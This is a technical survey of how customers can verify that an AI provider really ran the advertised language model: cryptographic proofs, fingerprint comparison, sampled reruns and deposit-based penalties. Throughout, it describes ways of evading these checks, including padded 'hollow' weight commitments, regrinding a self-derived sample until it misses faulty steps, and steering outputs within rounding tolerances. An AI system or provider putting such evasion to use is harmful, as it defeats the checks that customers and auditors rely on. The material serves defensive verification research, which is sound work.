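The number of shares also grows with the square of the length of the text. Solberg tested Sable on Qwen2.5-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that has 64 layers with 40 attention heads each. For a text of 4,096 tokens, the model computes about 21 billion shares, which account for a fifth of the 108 billion lookups in the proof. For 16,384 tokens, it computes about 344 billion, which account for nearly half of the lookups in that longer proof. Proving one text of 16,384 tokens took 1.57 times as long as proving four texts of 4,096.

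### What proofs have cost so far

In 2024, zkLLM proved a run of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 over 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds on an Nvidia A100, according to Solberg's comparison. Committing to the weights took another 986 seconds, but this step is needed only once. In *zkGPT* (2025), Qu, Sun and colleagues presented a proof system for GPT-2, a much smaller model with 124 million parameters.

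In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026), Pal, Zahran and colleagues still called zero-knowledge proofs infeasible for large models. They had an interest in saying so because they were proposing an alternative that needs less computation, but the judgment was reasonable at the time.

Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) presented *DeepProve*, a system that proves every token of an answer. They say that zkGPT covered only a single token and that zkLLM concentrated on particular parts of the model, such as softmax. A model writes one token at a time, but DeepProve can prove that the finished text is correct without reproducing that process, which keeps the proof smaller. Checking a proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds.

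FlashProve and Sable, both from November 2026, work on much larger models. FlashProve's test model, Llama 4 Maverick, has 400.7 billion parameters but is a mixture of experts, so each token uses only about 16 billion of them.

| System | Model | Hardware | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | LLaMA-2, 13B | One A100 | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2, 124M | 16-core processor | 21.8 seconds, number of tokens not stated |
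| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2 | Not in the abstract | About 174 tokens a minute |
| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3 | Not in the abstract | About 86 tokens a minute |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7B | One H100 | 223 seconds for 24 texts of 1,024 tokens |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | One RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |

The speeds reported for DeepProve and FlashProve are not directly comparable. DeepProve's figure is 174 tokens a minute. FlashProve's is about 110 a second, but that counts all the tokens the model reads, and by default each proof checks only one token, the most probable next one. Counting only the checked tokens, FlashProve's rate is 24 in 223 seconds, or six to seven a minute. FlashProve can also check every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard than whether each token was the most probable choice.

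DeepProve's speed depends on the number of machines as well. With the work spread over several, it reached 1,855 tokens a minute.

To adjust for model size, Solberg divides the proving time by the number of tokens and the number of parameters that each token uses. The result is 30.2 picoseconds for zkLLM, 0.56 for FlashProve and 0.48 to 0.75 for Sable on Qwen2.5-32B. Proving time per token and parameter fell by a factor of about 50 in two years, partly because of newer chips. Sable also saves work by leaving out zero knowledge, which zkLLM and FlashProve include.

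A provider would care more about how proving compares with ordinary serving, and that comparison depends heavily on the baseline. Song cites a figure for FlashProve of 71 to 93 times the prefill time, which is the time a model takes to process the prompt before it starts generating a response. The figure compares proving time per GPU with prefill on a well-optimized server of eight H100s.

Solberg reports that Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as his own integer serving program needs to read the prompt and write 16 tokens. Sable takes about 90 times as long as SGLang running an 8-bit floating-point copy of the model. SGLang reads a 4,096-token prompt in 0.46 seconds, so Sable would take about 200 times as long if compared with prefill alone, as in the FlashProve figure.

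At $2.50 an hour for the GPU, a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. Producing the answer with Solberg's serving program takes 1.86 seconds and costs about 0.13 cents. The cost of the proof is trivial for a legal opinion or a safety test, but it would multiply the cost of an ordinary chat service. Providers could spend less by proving only some answers, or only parts of the computation.

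The provider also has to send the proof to the customer. Sable's proof is 134.8 MiB for 4,096 tokens and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. FlashProve's is about 18.8 MB per request. Solberg plans to send only a smaller proof that the checking program accepted Sable's large one, but he has built only part of this.

The systems also differ in how much of the service they cover. Sable proves that the model followed the stopping rule and, if it chooses tokens at random, that it used a random seed fixed in advance. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and a reply that the provider cuts off early still passes verification.

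The company Attestable announced in August 2026 that it had made zero-knowledge proofs of inference practical. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Attestable labels its benchmarks as alpha results from a single H100. The company lists its 16,000-token limit and its use of integers for matrix products as temporary restrictions.

### Integers in the proof, floating point on the server

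Floating-point runs of the same model can differ slightly even when the provider is honest. The proof systems need a function with exactly one correct result, so they replace the model with an integer version. A provider can't reliably serve the floating-point model and prove the integer version afterwards, because the two may choose different tokens when the top candidates have nearly equal scores. The provider would then be unable to prove an honest answer.

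FlashProve's integer model would often give a different answer from the 16-bit original. According to Solberg, the two disagree about the most probable next token at 6.8% of positions in one sample of Wikipedia text and 9.4% in another. If disagreements occurred independently at 6.8% of positions, the integer model would reproduce an entire 100-token answer less than once in a thousand tries. Exact matches are probably more common than that, because a model's predictions tend to be more confident on its own text than on Wikipedia's, but a long answer would still have many chances to diverge.

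Song points out that failed proofs can also leak information. Whether a proof fails depends on hidden numbers inside the model, so someone who sends enough requests and notes which ones fail can learn about those numbers, even if every successful proof is zero-knowledge.

Solberg's solution is to serve the integer model itself. This makes the proof exact, but the model gets slightly worse:

| Version of Qwen2.5-32B | Same top token as the 16-bit model | Increase in perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K |
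|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | | | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| 8-bit floating point | 95.5% | 0.7% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| Sable's integer version | 86.3% | 8.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, MMLU is a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K is a set of school math problems. A loss of 1.4 points on MMLU is probably too small for most users to notice, but it is much larger than the loss from the 8-bit format that providers already use.

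Solberg traced about a third of the extra perplexity to the 8-bit numbers used to compute attention scores. He estimates that raising them to 12 bits would increase proving time by 30% for 4,096 tokens and by 68% for 16,384.

The integer model also runs more slowly on a busy server. With 32 requests at once, each with a 4,096-token prompt and a 512-token answer, it produced 213 tokens per second in total, compared with 366 for the 8-bit floating-point version on SGLang. A provider would therefore need about 1.7 times as much hardware to handle the same load, not counting the hardware needed to generate proofs. Better software could narrow the gap, since much of the delay came from how Solberg's program processes prompts. With a single request, the integer version generated tokens slightly faster.

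A provider could openly sell the integer model as a separate product, with its own commitment and benchmark results. Customers who need proof could choose it and accept the lower quality. The proof would not cover the floating-point model sold to everyone else. Song's own design leaves the floating-point service unchanged and proves random samples of its computation to within a permitted rounding error.

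### A valid proof about the wrong weights

Even an exact proof shows only that the committed weights produced the answer. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) describes how a dishonest developer could exploit this with a closed model. The developer advertises a large model but commits to the weights of a small one padded with parts that don't affect the answer, such as layers that pass their input through unchanged. The proof is still valid because the committed weights did produce the answer.

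Gong and colleagues tested the idea on a small model with 6 layers and a width of 512, but declared it as having 12 layers and a width of 1,024. The verifier accepted the proofs, and the answers and serving time were the same as the small model's. A genuine model of the declared size took 2.4 times as long to read a prompt and 3.1 times as long to generate text.

But even with the padding, proving an answer took 4.81 times as long as for the small model, about the same as for the genuine large one. The trick is worthwhile only if the developer serves many answers and proves few of them, because the work saved in serving an answer is tiny compared with the work of proving it. The trick also weakens Song's argument that making a valid record takes at least as much work as honest service, since that is true only if the committed weights need as much work as their declared size suggests.

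The reviewers who accepted the paper for a security conference doubted that developers would have much reason to exaggerate a model's size this way. Customers usually judge a model by its answers, and a hollow model gives exactly the same answers as the small one inside it. A benchmark may reveal a large exaggeration, and a developer gains little from a small one. The attack would matter most where prices or rules depend on the number of parameters. Gong and colleagues argue that even small savings add up when a provider serves enough requests.

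Gong and colleagues discuss several remedies. A developer could prove that its weight matrices are not full of zeros, but the proofs would take more computation, and a dishonest developer could design padding that passes the test. Auditors could send unexpected difficult prompts or switch off parts of the model to see whether the answers change. The researchers say these checks make cheating riskier but give no firm guarantee. Trusted hardware could show that the server ran every declared layer. This would remove the saving from skipping layers, but verification would again depend on trusting the chip.

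The problem does not arise for open-weight models, because anyone can recompute the commitment from the published files. For closed weights, Solberg notes a further risk in his own system. A developer could commit to weights outside the permitted range, and the equations would then no longer be guaranteed never to wrap around. Proving once per release that every weight is in range would fix this, and would take about 33 billion lookups for a 32-billion-parameter model. He has not built that proof, and it would not show whether the weights belong to the model the developer advertises.

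## Can checking only some answers be enough?

Proving every answer takes a provider dozens of times as much computation as producing the answers. Checking a random sample takes much less, and for an open-weight model it doesn't require a full cryptographic proof. A verifier who has the weights can run the model on the sampled requests and check whether the provider's answers are consistent with the model. The verifier could be a customer, a gateway, or a company that customers pay to do the checking. Closed models need other methods because outsiders can't rerun them.

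### How many answers to check

Suppose a provider answers a share f of its requests with a cheaper model. One random check misses the substitution with probability 1 − f, and k independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of catching at least one substituted answer is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^k

If a share f of the answers would fail a check, the verifier must check at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f) randomly chosen answers to have a 95% chance of catching one or more of them. That is 29 checks if f is 10% and 299 if f is 1%. For small f, the number is about 3/f.

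The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the service. A provider with ten million answers a day needs about as many as one with ten thousand. Checking 299 answers of 500 tokens each would cover about 150,000 tokens. *DiFR* puts the cost of generating text at a few dollars per million tokens, so the checks would cost less than a dollar.

Spot checks are also much better than text-only tests at catching a provider that mixes in answers from another model. If the provider substitutes 20% of answers, a test that compares two samples of text may need more than 6,000 answers to detect it. If the verifier can judge each answer separately, 14 checks are enough.

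The formula holds only if each check is accurate. If a check recognizes a substituted answer with probability d, the verifier must replace f with f × d. With f at 10% and d at 50%, the number of checks rises from 29 to 59. If a method wrongly rejects 3% of honest answers, an honest provider has a 59% chance of failing at least one of 29 checks. The verifier then has to tolerate a few failures, which requires more checks.

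The provider must also be unable to tell which answers the verifier will check. Customers can already spot-check hosts of open-weight models by switching off random sampling and replaying the answers on a trusted copy. *DiFR* warns that a dishonest host could use the real model for these requests and a worse one for the rest. A host could also cheat only the customers who never check. The verifier therefore has to sample from all customers' ordinary traffic.

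### Fixing the answers before the draw

The provider has to commit to its records before the verifier chooses which ones to check. If it knew the sample in advance, it could run the right model for those requests and a cheaper one for everything else. Every hour, for example, the provider could build a hash tree over its requests, answers and supporting evidence and publish the root, after which it could no longer replace a bad entry with a good one. The verifier would then draw the sample, and the provider would reveal the selected entries with the hashes that connect them to the root.

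The provider must not control which answers are sampled either. If the sample were derived from a hash of the provider's root, the provider could change an irrelevant detail, compute a new root, and repeat this until the sample missed every substituted answer. If 10% of answers are substituted and the verifier checks 29, 4.7% of samples miss them all, so the provider would need about 21 attempts on average, and hashing takes little compute. The verifier can prevent this by choosing the random numbers itself after it has seen the root.

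Some methods need only the answer's text, so the provider commits to an answer by delivering it. If a method also needs evidence about the internal computation, the provider has to send that evidence with the answer. Otherwise, it could wait and produce the evidence only for the sampled requests.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that used this arrangement to train a reasoning model on text generated by untrusted machines. Each machine committed to its computations, and verifiers could then check batches at random. Valid batches earned a reward and invalid ones a penalty. Because the checks were unpredictable, the safest course was to compute every batch honestly.

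### Reading an answer again

Even if the provider was honest, rerunning a prompt on the same model may not give the same text, because rounding depends on the order in which numbers are added. *DiFR* cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that sent one prompt 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. With random sampling off, the model still gave 80 different answers. In a mixture-of-experts model, other customers' requests can also influence which experts process a token.

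The verifier can avoid much of this by running the model on the prompt and the provider's finished text, instead of generating a new answer, and looking at what the model computes at each position. If the model would have picked a different word at one position, that difference doesn't carry forward, because the verifier always continues from the provider's text.

Reading is also faster than writing, because a model writes one token at a time but can read many in parallel. According to *DiFR*, reading is often three to five times as fast, and *INTELLECT-2* reports checks up to 100 times as fast as the original generation. Small differences remain between the verifier's numbers and the original ones, so the verifier has to decide how large a difference to accept.

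### Comparing internal numbers

Each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers called activations. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares a compressed form of the last layer's activations. Rounding mainly disturbs small values, so the method keeps only the 128 largest from one token in every 32. It stores their positions and values as the coefficients of a polynomial through those 128 points. This takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, compared with 262 KB for the complete last-layer activations of Llama 3.1 8B.

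The verifier runs the text through its own copy of the model and compares the same 128 values. Each value is a floating-point number, with an exponent that sets its scale and a mantissa that holds its digits. For 16-bit models, a fingerprint fails if more than 38 exponents differ, or if the mantissas of the values whose exponents match differ by more than 10 steps on average or more than 8 at the median.

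Ong and colleagues tested the method with three models, two kinds of GPU and three versions of the attention software. Honest runs had at most 28 mismatches among the 128 exponents. There were at least 125 mismatches when the verifier used a different model from the provider, and at least 67 when the prompt included a hidden three-word instruction to praise tacos. The method made no errors in these tests, but the researchers had chosen its limits after studying the numerical differences in some of the same experiments. Computing the fingerprint added 0.26 milliseconds per token.

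Compressed weights are harder to detect. Ong and colleagues say the margin between 8-bit and 16-bit runs is small, and that the method might distinguish them reliably only if provider and verifier use the same hardware and software. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) found that TOPLOC detected only 62% of runs with 4-bit weights. *DiFR* reports much better results from the same fingerprints with a separate classifier trained for each model, which suggests that the fixed limits are the weak point.

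*DiFR* also proposes its own fingerprint, Activation-DiFR. It multiplies the activations by a random matrix, which reduces thousands of numbers to a few while roughly preserving the distances between activation vectors. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights almost perfectly, and the method needed 25 to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

A matching fingerprint shows that the right model read the text, but a different model may have written it. A provider could have a small model write the answer, run the large model over the finished text once, and send the genuine fingerprints from that pass. Because reading costs several times less than writing, the provider could save more than half the cost if the small model is cheap enough. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect this.

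### Replaying the random choices

To check how the words were chosen, the verifier has to reproduce the sampling. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Many serving programs then add random noise to each score and pick the token with the highest total. A number called the seed determines all of the noise, so a verifier who uses the provider's seed adds the same noise.

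Suppose the model gives "cat" a score of 3.0 and "dog" 2.6, and the seed produces noise of 0.1 for "cat" and 0.9 for "dog". The totals are 3.1 and 3.5, so the next token has to be "dog". Rounding might shift a total by a hundredth, which would matter only if two tokens were almost tied. If the provider's text says "cat", it is off by 0.4. Token-DiFR, the main method in *DiFR*, calculates this gap for every token:

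gap = (ℓᵥ + T × gᵥ) − (ℓₚ + T × gₚ)

where v is the verifier's token, p is the provider's, ℓ is the logit, g is the noise, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the noise counts. The gap is zero when the tokens agree, and more than 98% of them do in honest runs. The verifier caps very large gaps and averages the rest.

The researchers tested three models of 8 to 30 billion parameters, with about a million tokens for each configuration, and allowed false alarms in at most 1% of cases. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect an 8-bit cache, the store of intermediate numbers that a model keeps for earlier tokens. The rank-based test described earlier could not reliably detect 8-bit weights, but Token-DiFR could do so with a few thousand tokens. It adds no work for the provider, apart from supporting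 seeds that customers can set.

The shared seed also makes the method hard to fool. The researchers compared it with a simpler check that measures the average probability of the answer's tokens. They made the simpler check barely better than guessing by adjusting the 4-bit model's temperature, but the token-by-token comparison still worked.

For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the standard version of the test could no longer reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the researchers accepted output from several kinds of chips as honest. They also had to exclude a widely used program from Hugging Face because its honest runs differed from the reference about as much as an 8-bit cache did. The verifier has to decide whether to accept such a program, as well as whether an 8-bit copy may use the original's name.

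A single 300-token answer can be enough to detect 4-bit weights, so the formula for random checks applies directly. Subtler changes show up only in an average over many answers. If a provider makes such a change in 10% of its answers, the average moves a tenth as far, and the verifier needs roughly 100 times as much text. For an 8-bit cache, that is up to 500,000 tokens, which would still cost only a few dollars. But a shift this small may be indistinguishable from the ordinary differences between chips used by honest providers, and collecting more text doesn't remove those differences.

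Replaying the choices can also catch faults that attestation can't, such as the compiler fault that made Claude drop the most probable token. *DiFR* simulated a related fault by making the sampler choose 1% of tokens at random from the top candidates, without using the model's scores. The test detected this on Llama 3.1 8B with a modest amount of text. The verifier needs a copy of the software without the fault, or it will make the same mistake.

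### Checking without running the whole model

All these methods require a verifier that can run the model, which for Kimi K2 means 16 high-end processors. In *SVIP*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) designed a test that a customer can run on an ordinary computer. A trusted platform, such as a marketplace for computing power, uses the real model once to train some small networks. For each prompt, the provider runs one of these networks on the model's activations and returns about 4 KB of numbers. The customer uses another network to turn these numbers into a prediction, then compares it with a label calculated from the prompt and a secret. The provider receives only a scrambled form of the secret, so it can't calculate the label.

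Without the secret, a provider that ran no model could construct numbers that passed 99.9% of the time. Even when the customer uses a secret, a provider can learn to imitate the right numbers from several hundred examples, so the customer has to switch to a new secret every 400 to 600 prompts. The platform also has to retrain the networks after 200,000 secrets.

Sun and colleagues tested five models with 13 to 70 billion parameters. Their test accepted answers from a smaller substitute less than 3% of the time, but it also rejected 3.0 to 4.4% of honest answers, with a threshold set to reject about 5%. For Llama 3.1 70B, it rejected 3.13% of honest answers and accepted 0.81% of answers from Llama 2 7B. If a provider used Llama 2 7B for 10% of its answers, about 12.7% of all its answers would fail. A customer could tell this provider from an honest one by checking 80 answers and allowing up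 to five failures, with less than a 5% chance of error either way. A test that made no errors would need only 29 checks.

The substitute models had at most 7 billion parameters, so these results don't show whether the test can detect a quantized copy of the right model. The returned numbers also depend only on the prompt, so a provider could in principle run the right model on the prompt and have a cheaper one write the answer.

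In another approach, by Baser and colleagues, the provider commits to the activations of every layer under a single root. The verifier then picks some layers, and the provider reveals selected numbers from those layers, with short proofs that the numbers belong to the root. The verifier recomputes the numbers from their inputs and the public weights, which doesn't require a GPU, and accepts small rounding differences.

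The detection formula applies inside a single answer here. If the verifier picks a faulty layer with probability p, a share ρ of that layer's numbers is wrong, and the verifier checks k of them, it finds the fault with probability of at least

p × [1 − (1 − ρ)^k]

With p at 50%, ρ at 10% and 29 checks, this is about 48%.

Baser and colleagues prefer to check the layers where a change is most likely to affect the answer, but a provider that knows this can tamper with the others. When the verifier always checked the same layers, such a provider was never caught, although only 3.98% of its attacks changed the answer. When the verifier chose layers completely at random, 19.82% of attacks went undetected, but 10.62% both went undetected and changed the answer. Combining the two methods gives every layer some chance of being checked while concentrating on the sensitive ones.

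The following results come from different attacks and models, so the detection rates are not directly comparable:

| Method | Extra data | What it detected | Honest answers rejected | Extra work for the provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | 258 bytes per 32 tokens | Every changed model and prompt tested | None | 0.26 ms per token |
| SVIP | About 4 KB per prompt | 97.6–100% of answers from smaller models | 3.0–4.4% | 1.7 ms per prompt on a 13B model |
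| Token-DiFR | None | 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, almost perfectly | Up to 1% | None |
| TensorCommitments | 880 bytes per answer | 96.0% of attacks | Not in the headline comparison | 0.97% of the time to answer |

In the comparison by Baser and colleagues, TOPLOC detected 82.59% of attacks and SVIP 67%. TOPLOC examines only the last layer, and several of the attacks were designed to leave that layer almost unchanged. The new method outperformed TOPLOC in this comparison, but the two performed about equally on TOPLOC's original attacks. The new method also depends on a one-time setup, and anyone who kept the secret numbers from that setup could forge proofs.

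### Making reruns identical

A verifier wouldn't need any tolerance if honest runs always gave identical numbers. Deterministic serving software achieves this by doing the arithmetic in the same order however many customers share the chip. Thinking Machines Lab has shown that this removes much of the variation when the model, software and hardware stay the same. The verifier can then rerun an answer once and check for an exact match.

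Even small changes would be hard to hide. If a slightly wrong configuration changed only 1% of tokens, a 300-token answer would come out unchanged less than 5% of the time. Honest providers would not trigger false alarms.

Fixing the order of operations slows the server, because it can no longer choose the fastest order for each load. The provider and verifier also have to use the same kind of chip and the same program. According to *DiFR*, statistical checks will probably remain necessary because real services run on a mixture of hardware and custom software. Anthropic would need a separate reference for each of its three families of chips.

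### Results that stand unless somebody objects

Exact reruns allow a different kind of check, called optimistic verification. Everyone accepts an answer by default, but other parties have a limited time to challenge it, and detailed checking starts only if someone does.

dcolley (2026), in *Verifiable AI Inference*, a survey posted on GitHub, describes how this works in opML, a system that settles disputes on a blockchain. The provider runs the model at normal speed and publishes the result. If a challenger gets a different result, both sides commit to the state of the computer's memory after each step. They agree on the starting state and disagree on the final one, so there must be a first step where they part.

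To find the step where they first disagree, they compare their states halfway through. If the states match, the disagreement is in the second half. Otherwise, it is in the first. Each round halves the range, so ten rounds are enough for 1,024 steps and 40 for about a trillion. The blockchain program then executes the one remaining step to determine who was right, without having to run the whole model.

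This procedure could wrongly blame an honest provider if the computation isn't exactly reproducible. Two computers that both run the model correctly but round differently would get different results at some step, and the search would find that step. Verde, a system from the company Gensyn, therefore uses software that produces identical bits on different machines. A customer sends the same job to several providers and compares their results, along with hashes recorded during the run. If they differ, a referee settles the dispute.

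Verde works as long as at least one of those providers is honest, and opML works as long as one honest challenger is watching. But Verde's customers have to pay for every job at least twice, and Sun and colleagues point out that supposedly separate providers may belong to the same owner. With opML, customers pay for one run but have to wait for the challenge period to end. dcolley compares this period to the seven days usual in similar blockchain systems, which is far too long for a chat. A customer could instead read the answer immediately and claim compensation if a challenge later succeeds.

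### When cheating doesn't pay

Compensation requires money that the provider can't withdraw when somebody catches it. Many of these systems therefore ask for a deposit in advance. Let R be the price of an answer, g the saving from using a cheaper model, q the probability that a check catches a given substituted answer, and P the penalty. A provider that cheats gains g, but with probability q it loses both the payment and the penalty. Cheating doesn't pay if

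q × (R + P) > g

Suppose an answer costs one cent, cheating saves half a cent, and the verifier accurately checks 1% of answers. The penalty then has to exceed 49 cents, or 49 times the price, to make cheating unprofitable. If the verifier checks only one answer in a thousand, the penalty has to exceed $4.99.

The deposit must cover all the penalties that can build up before anyone collects them, so faster checks allow a smaller deposit. Suppose a provider saves $5,000 by cheating on a million answers in a day, and the checks take place that night. They catch about 10,000 answers, which should cost the provider $4,900 in penalties and $100 in lost payments. If it had deposited only $1,000, it would lose $1,100 in total and still be $3,900 ahead.

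False alarms would also cost honest providers money. With the same 1% of answers checked and a 49-cent penalty, a method that rejects 1% of honest answers would cost an honest provider 0.5% of its revenue. If the method rejected 3% of honest answers, the loss would be 1.5%, which could be a large part of a small host's profit. Providers would need a way to appeal, such as a second rerun on matching hardware.

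Verifiers also need an incentive to do the checks. If nearly every provider is honest, a lazy verifier can report that everything matches without running anything. Proof-of-sampling schemes, which rerun a random share of answers, therefore require deposits from verifiers too. According to Song, these verifiers must hold the model. Sun and colleagues object that schemes based on rewards and penalties assume that providers act rationally, never make mistakes and don't collude.

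Penalties based on savings also don't account for other motives. Anthropic's hidden restriction on Fable 5 had no obvious effect on cost, so a penalty based on savings would have been close to zero.

### What the verifier needs

To replay an answer, the verifier needs the weights, the complete prompt and the seed. *DiFR* also lists the code that picks the tokens, and recommends that hosts of open-weight models agree on a standard version. Providers would also have to let customers choose the seed for each request. A verifier other than the customer would be able to read the customer's conversation, which may rule out outside verifiers for medical or legal work.

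SVIP and TensorCommitments reduce the computing power the verifier needs, but both require access to the model's weights. In SVIP the platform needs them to train its networks, and in TensorCommitments the verifier uses them to recompute parts of the model.

The developer of a closed model can use these methods on its own servers, and might have found the August 2025 faults sooner by doing so. Customers can't use them because they lack the weights, the hidden part of the prompt and usually the seed.

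## Can sampled proofs work when the weights are secret?

The provider of a closed model could commit to a record of the whole run, then prove cryptographically that a few pieces, chosen at random afterward, follow from the committed weights. Anyone could check the proof without the weights.

*NANOZK*, an earlier paper aimed at proprietary APIs, gave each layer of a model its own zero-knowledge proof. Lim and Yong (2026) write in *Seal, Then Sample* that NANOZK needs the proofs of all layers for its full guarantee. Their method, Sampled Layerwise Proofs (SLP), proves only some of the layers.

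### Five pieces of a 70-billion-parameter run

SLP cuts the computation into chunks, two for each layer and three more. Llama-2-70B has 80 layers and so 163 chunks. The procedure is:

1. The provider runs the model and records the activations at every boundary between chunks.
2. It commits to all the boundaries, which seals the run. Neighboring chunks share a boundary, so the provider can't show different numbers to each.
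3. A random draw selects some chunks. The first and last chunks always join them, because they tie the run to the customer's prompt and answer.
4. The provider proves that each selected chunk correctly turns the numbers at its start into the numbers at its end.

| Model | Chunks proved | Sealing and proving | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M | 5 of 27 | 28.0 s | 916 KiB | 0.16 s |
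| TinyLlama, 1.1B | 7 of 47 | 276.8 s | 1.77 MiB | 1.7 s |
| TinyLlama, 1.1B | All 47 | 1,256.1 s | 25.98 MiB | 17.7 s |
| Llama-2-70B | 5 of 163 | 1,259 s | 4.34 MiB | 46.3 s |

On TinyLlama, sampling cut the proving time to 22% of what a full proof takes. The Llama-2-70B result comes from a single run limited to eight tokens, and generating the record took another 13.5 hours before the proof could start.

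Three of the five chunks in that run were picked at random from 161 candidates. If a provider had skipped half the candidates, the draw would have had an 87.5% chance of including at least one bad chunk. If only one chunk were wrong, the chance would have been 3/161, or 1.9%. Skipping a single chunk saves a provider almost no money, but one bad chunk would be enough to add a hidden steering vector.

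Lim and Yong also found that the time needed for a proof depends much more on model size than on text length. They could therefore pack twelve short requests into one TinyLlama proof, which took 181.9 seconds, compared with 99 seconds for a single request. However, all twelve requests share one draw, so a draw that misses a fault misses it for every customer in the batch.

### Trying again until the draw is harmless

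A provider that derives the draw from a hash of its own sealed record can change the record and draw again. Lim and Yong carried out this attack on GPT-2. They invented the numbers at one boundary, which made two chunks wrong, and kept changing those numbers until the draw avoided both chunks. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. On average they needed 1.35 attempts with three random samples and three attempts with ten.

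SLP therefore needs an outside party to supply the random numbers after the provider has sealed the run, and a trusted service to ensure that each request is sealed only once. The software accepts outside random numbers, but the trusted service doesn't exist yet.

The prototype's proofs are also not zero-knowledge, so they may reveal information about the weights. They cover a copy of the model converted to whole numbers. For TinyLlama, this copy chose the same most probable token as the original at about 85% of positions, but nobody has measured the agreement for the 70B copy. The cryptographic setup used test parameters, and whoever generated them could know a secret that allows forgery. Both researchers work for TrueOpen, which plans to use the method in a commercial network. SLP shows that sampling reduces the computation needed for proofs, but a developer with secret weights could not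 safely publish these proofs.

### What FlashProve-Next adds

Song's FlashProve-Next is designed to hide the weights and to check the floating-point model that customers use. Despite its name, it is not a new version of FlashProve, which Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Song, an independent researcher, is the preprint's only author. Nobody appears to have published a test or critique of it.

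The process has four stages:

1. **Commitment.** The provider publishes the model_id, its commitment to the weights and configuration. This includes the secret key behind the random token choices and the rounding error allowed for each operation. A one-time proof shows that the commitment is well formed. For Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, this proof took about an hour.
2. **Recording.** While the model answers, software copies the inputs of every matrix multiplication and attention step, along with other intermediate results.
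3. **Draw.** After the answer is complete, the provider commits to the record. A hash of that commitment, the request and the full answer then determines which steps to check. Expensive steps are more likely to come up.
4. **Proof.** In the background, the provider proves that the selected steps are correct to within their permitted rounding error. The proof does not reveal which steps they were.

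The weights stay hidden inside the proof even where a check uses them, so the commitment doesn't wear out as FlashProve's does.

Song slightly overstates the case in describing the serving as unmodified. The provider has to add numbers at higher precision than some programs do by default, which reduced throughput by 1.2 to 2.7% on Qwen3-0.6B. It also has to adopt a new rule for picking tokens, which reduced throughput by another 3.8 to 7.2%, and give up the standard form of speculative decoding. The first recording software cut throughput by 53 to 85%. A later version, tested on a model with 4 billion parameters, cut it by 1.2% for one short request and 13.1% for eight long ones.

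### How much rounding to forgive

A fixed tolerance, such as 1% of the result, would reject honest work. Between 512 and 1,024, the 16-bit format bf16 can hold only multiples of four. If a chip rounds 1,001 and 999 before subtracting, both become 1,000 and the result is 0 instead of 2. The error is as large as the correct result, even though the chip rounded correctly.

FlashProve-Next calculates a separate tolerance for each step from the magnitude of its inputs. It starts each check from the inputs the server recorded, so errors from earlier steps don't add up. Checking a whole layer at once would not work because the possible errors multiply. For Qwen3-0.6B, the tolerance for a layer was about 10⁸⁷ times the change the layer makes, so any numbers would have passed.

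A provider can still abuse small tolerances. Lim and Yong cite a result by Or Zamir, who constructed networks in which small deviations at each layer, all within tolerance, together steer the final output. This might help a provider that wants to influence answers secretly, though not one that only wants to save money. Song claims only that the provider did most of the computation, and acknowledges that two runs can both pass and still give different text.

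### What a failed proof gives away

Failed proofs can leak hidden information here too, if honest rounding sometimes exceeds the tolerance. Suppose a proof fails once in about a million answers when the hidden prompt contains a certain instruction, and never otherwise. If the instruction is there, someone who sends a million requests would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure.

Rounding can also depend on other customers' requests on the same chip, so one customer's failed proofs might reveal information about another's conversation. The provider can't solve this by reporting the failure as an outage, because the outage's timing would reveal the same information.

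The only complete remedy is a check that honest answers never fail. Song proves that they won't fail if the chip and its software stay within their declared rounding limits. In tests on two small models, none of 392,928 honest steps exceeded its tolerance, nor did any of about 3.8 million further checks on five models with up to 30 billion parameters.

However, the limits did not hold under a default setting of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The setting lets the chip store partial sums in 16 bits. On Qwen3-0.6B, this made 2,268 of 3,024 results from two kinds of matrix multiplication exceed the limits, by a factor of up to 31. A provider that overlooked the setting could not prove many of the answers it had produced honestly.

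How long a proof takes can also leak information. Anthropic left this risk out of the first version of FlashProve, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve-Next would release every proof at a fixed deadline, even if it was ready earlier.

### Why 315 samples

FlashProve-Next lets the provider compute the draw by hashing, so it has to assume that a dishonest provider will try again many times. If a share s of the computation is bad, the chance that k samples all miss it in at least one of Q attempts is at most

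Q × (1 − s)^k

Song allows 2⁶⁴ attempts over the life of the service and wants the chance that any of them succeeds to stay below 2⁻⁴⁰. If half of the computation is bad, each sample halves the chance of missing it, so 104 samples would be just enough. A 105th sample leaves room for other ways the proof system could fail.

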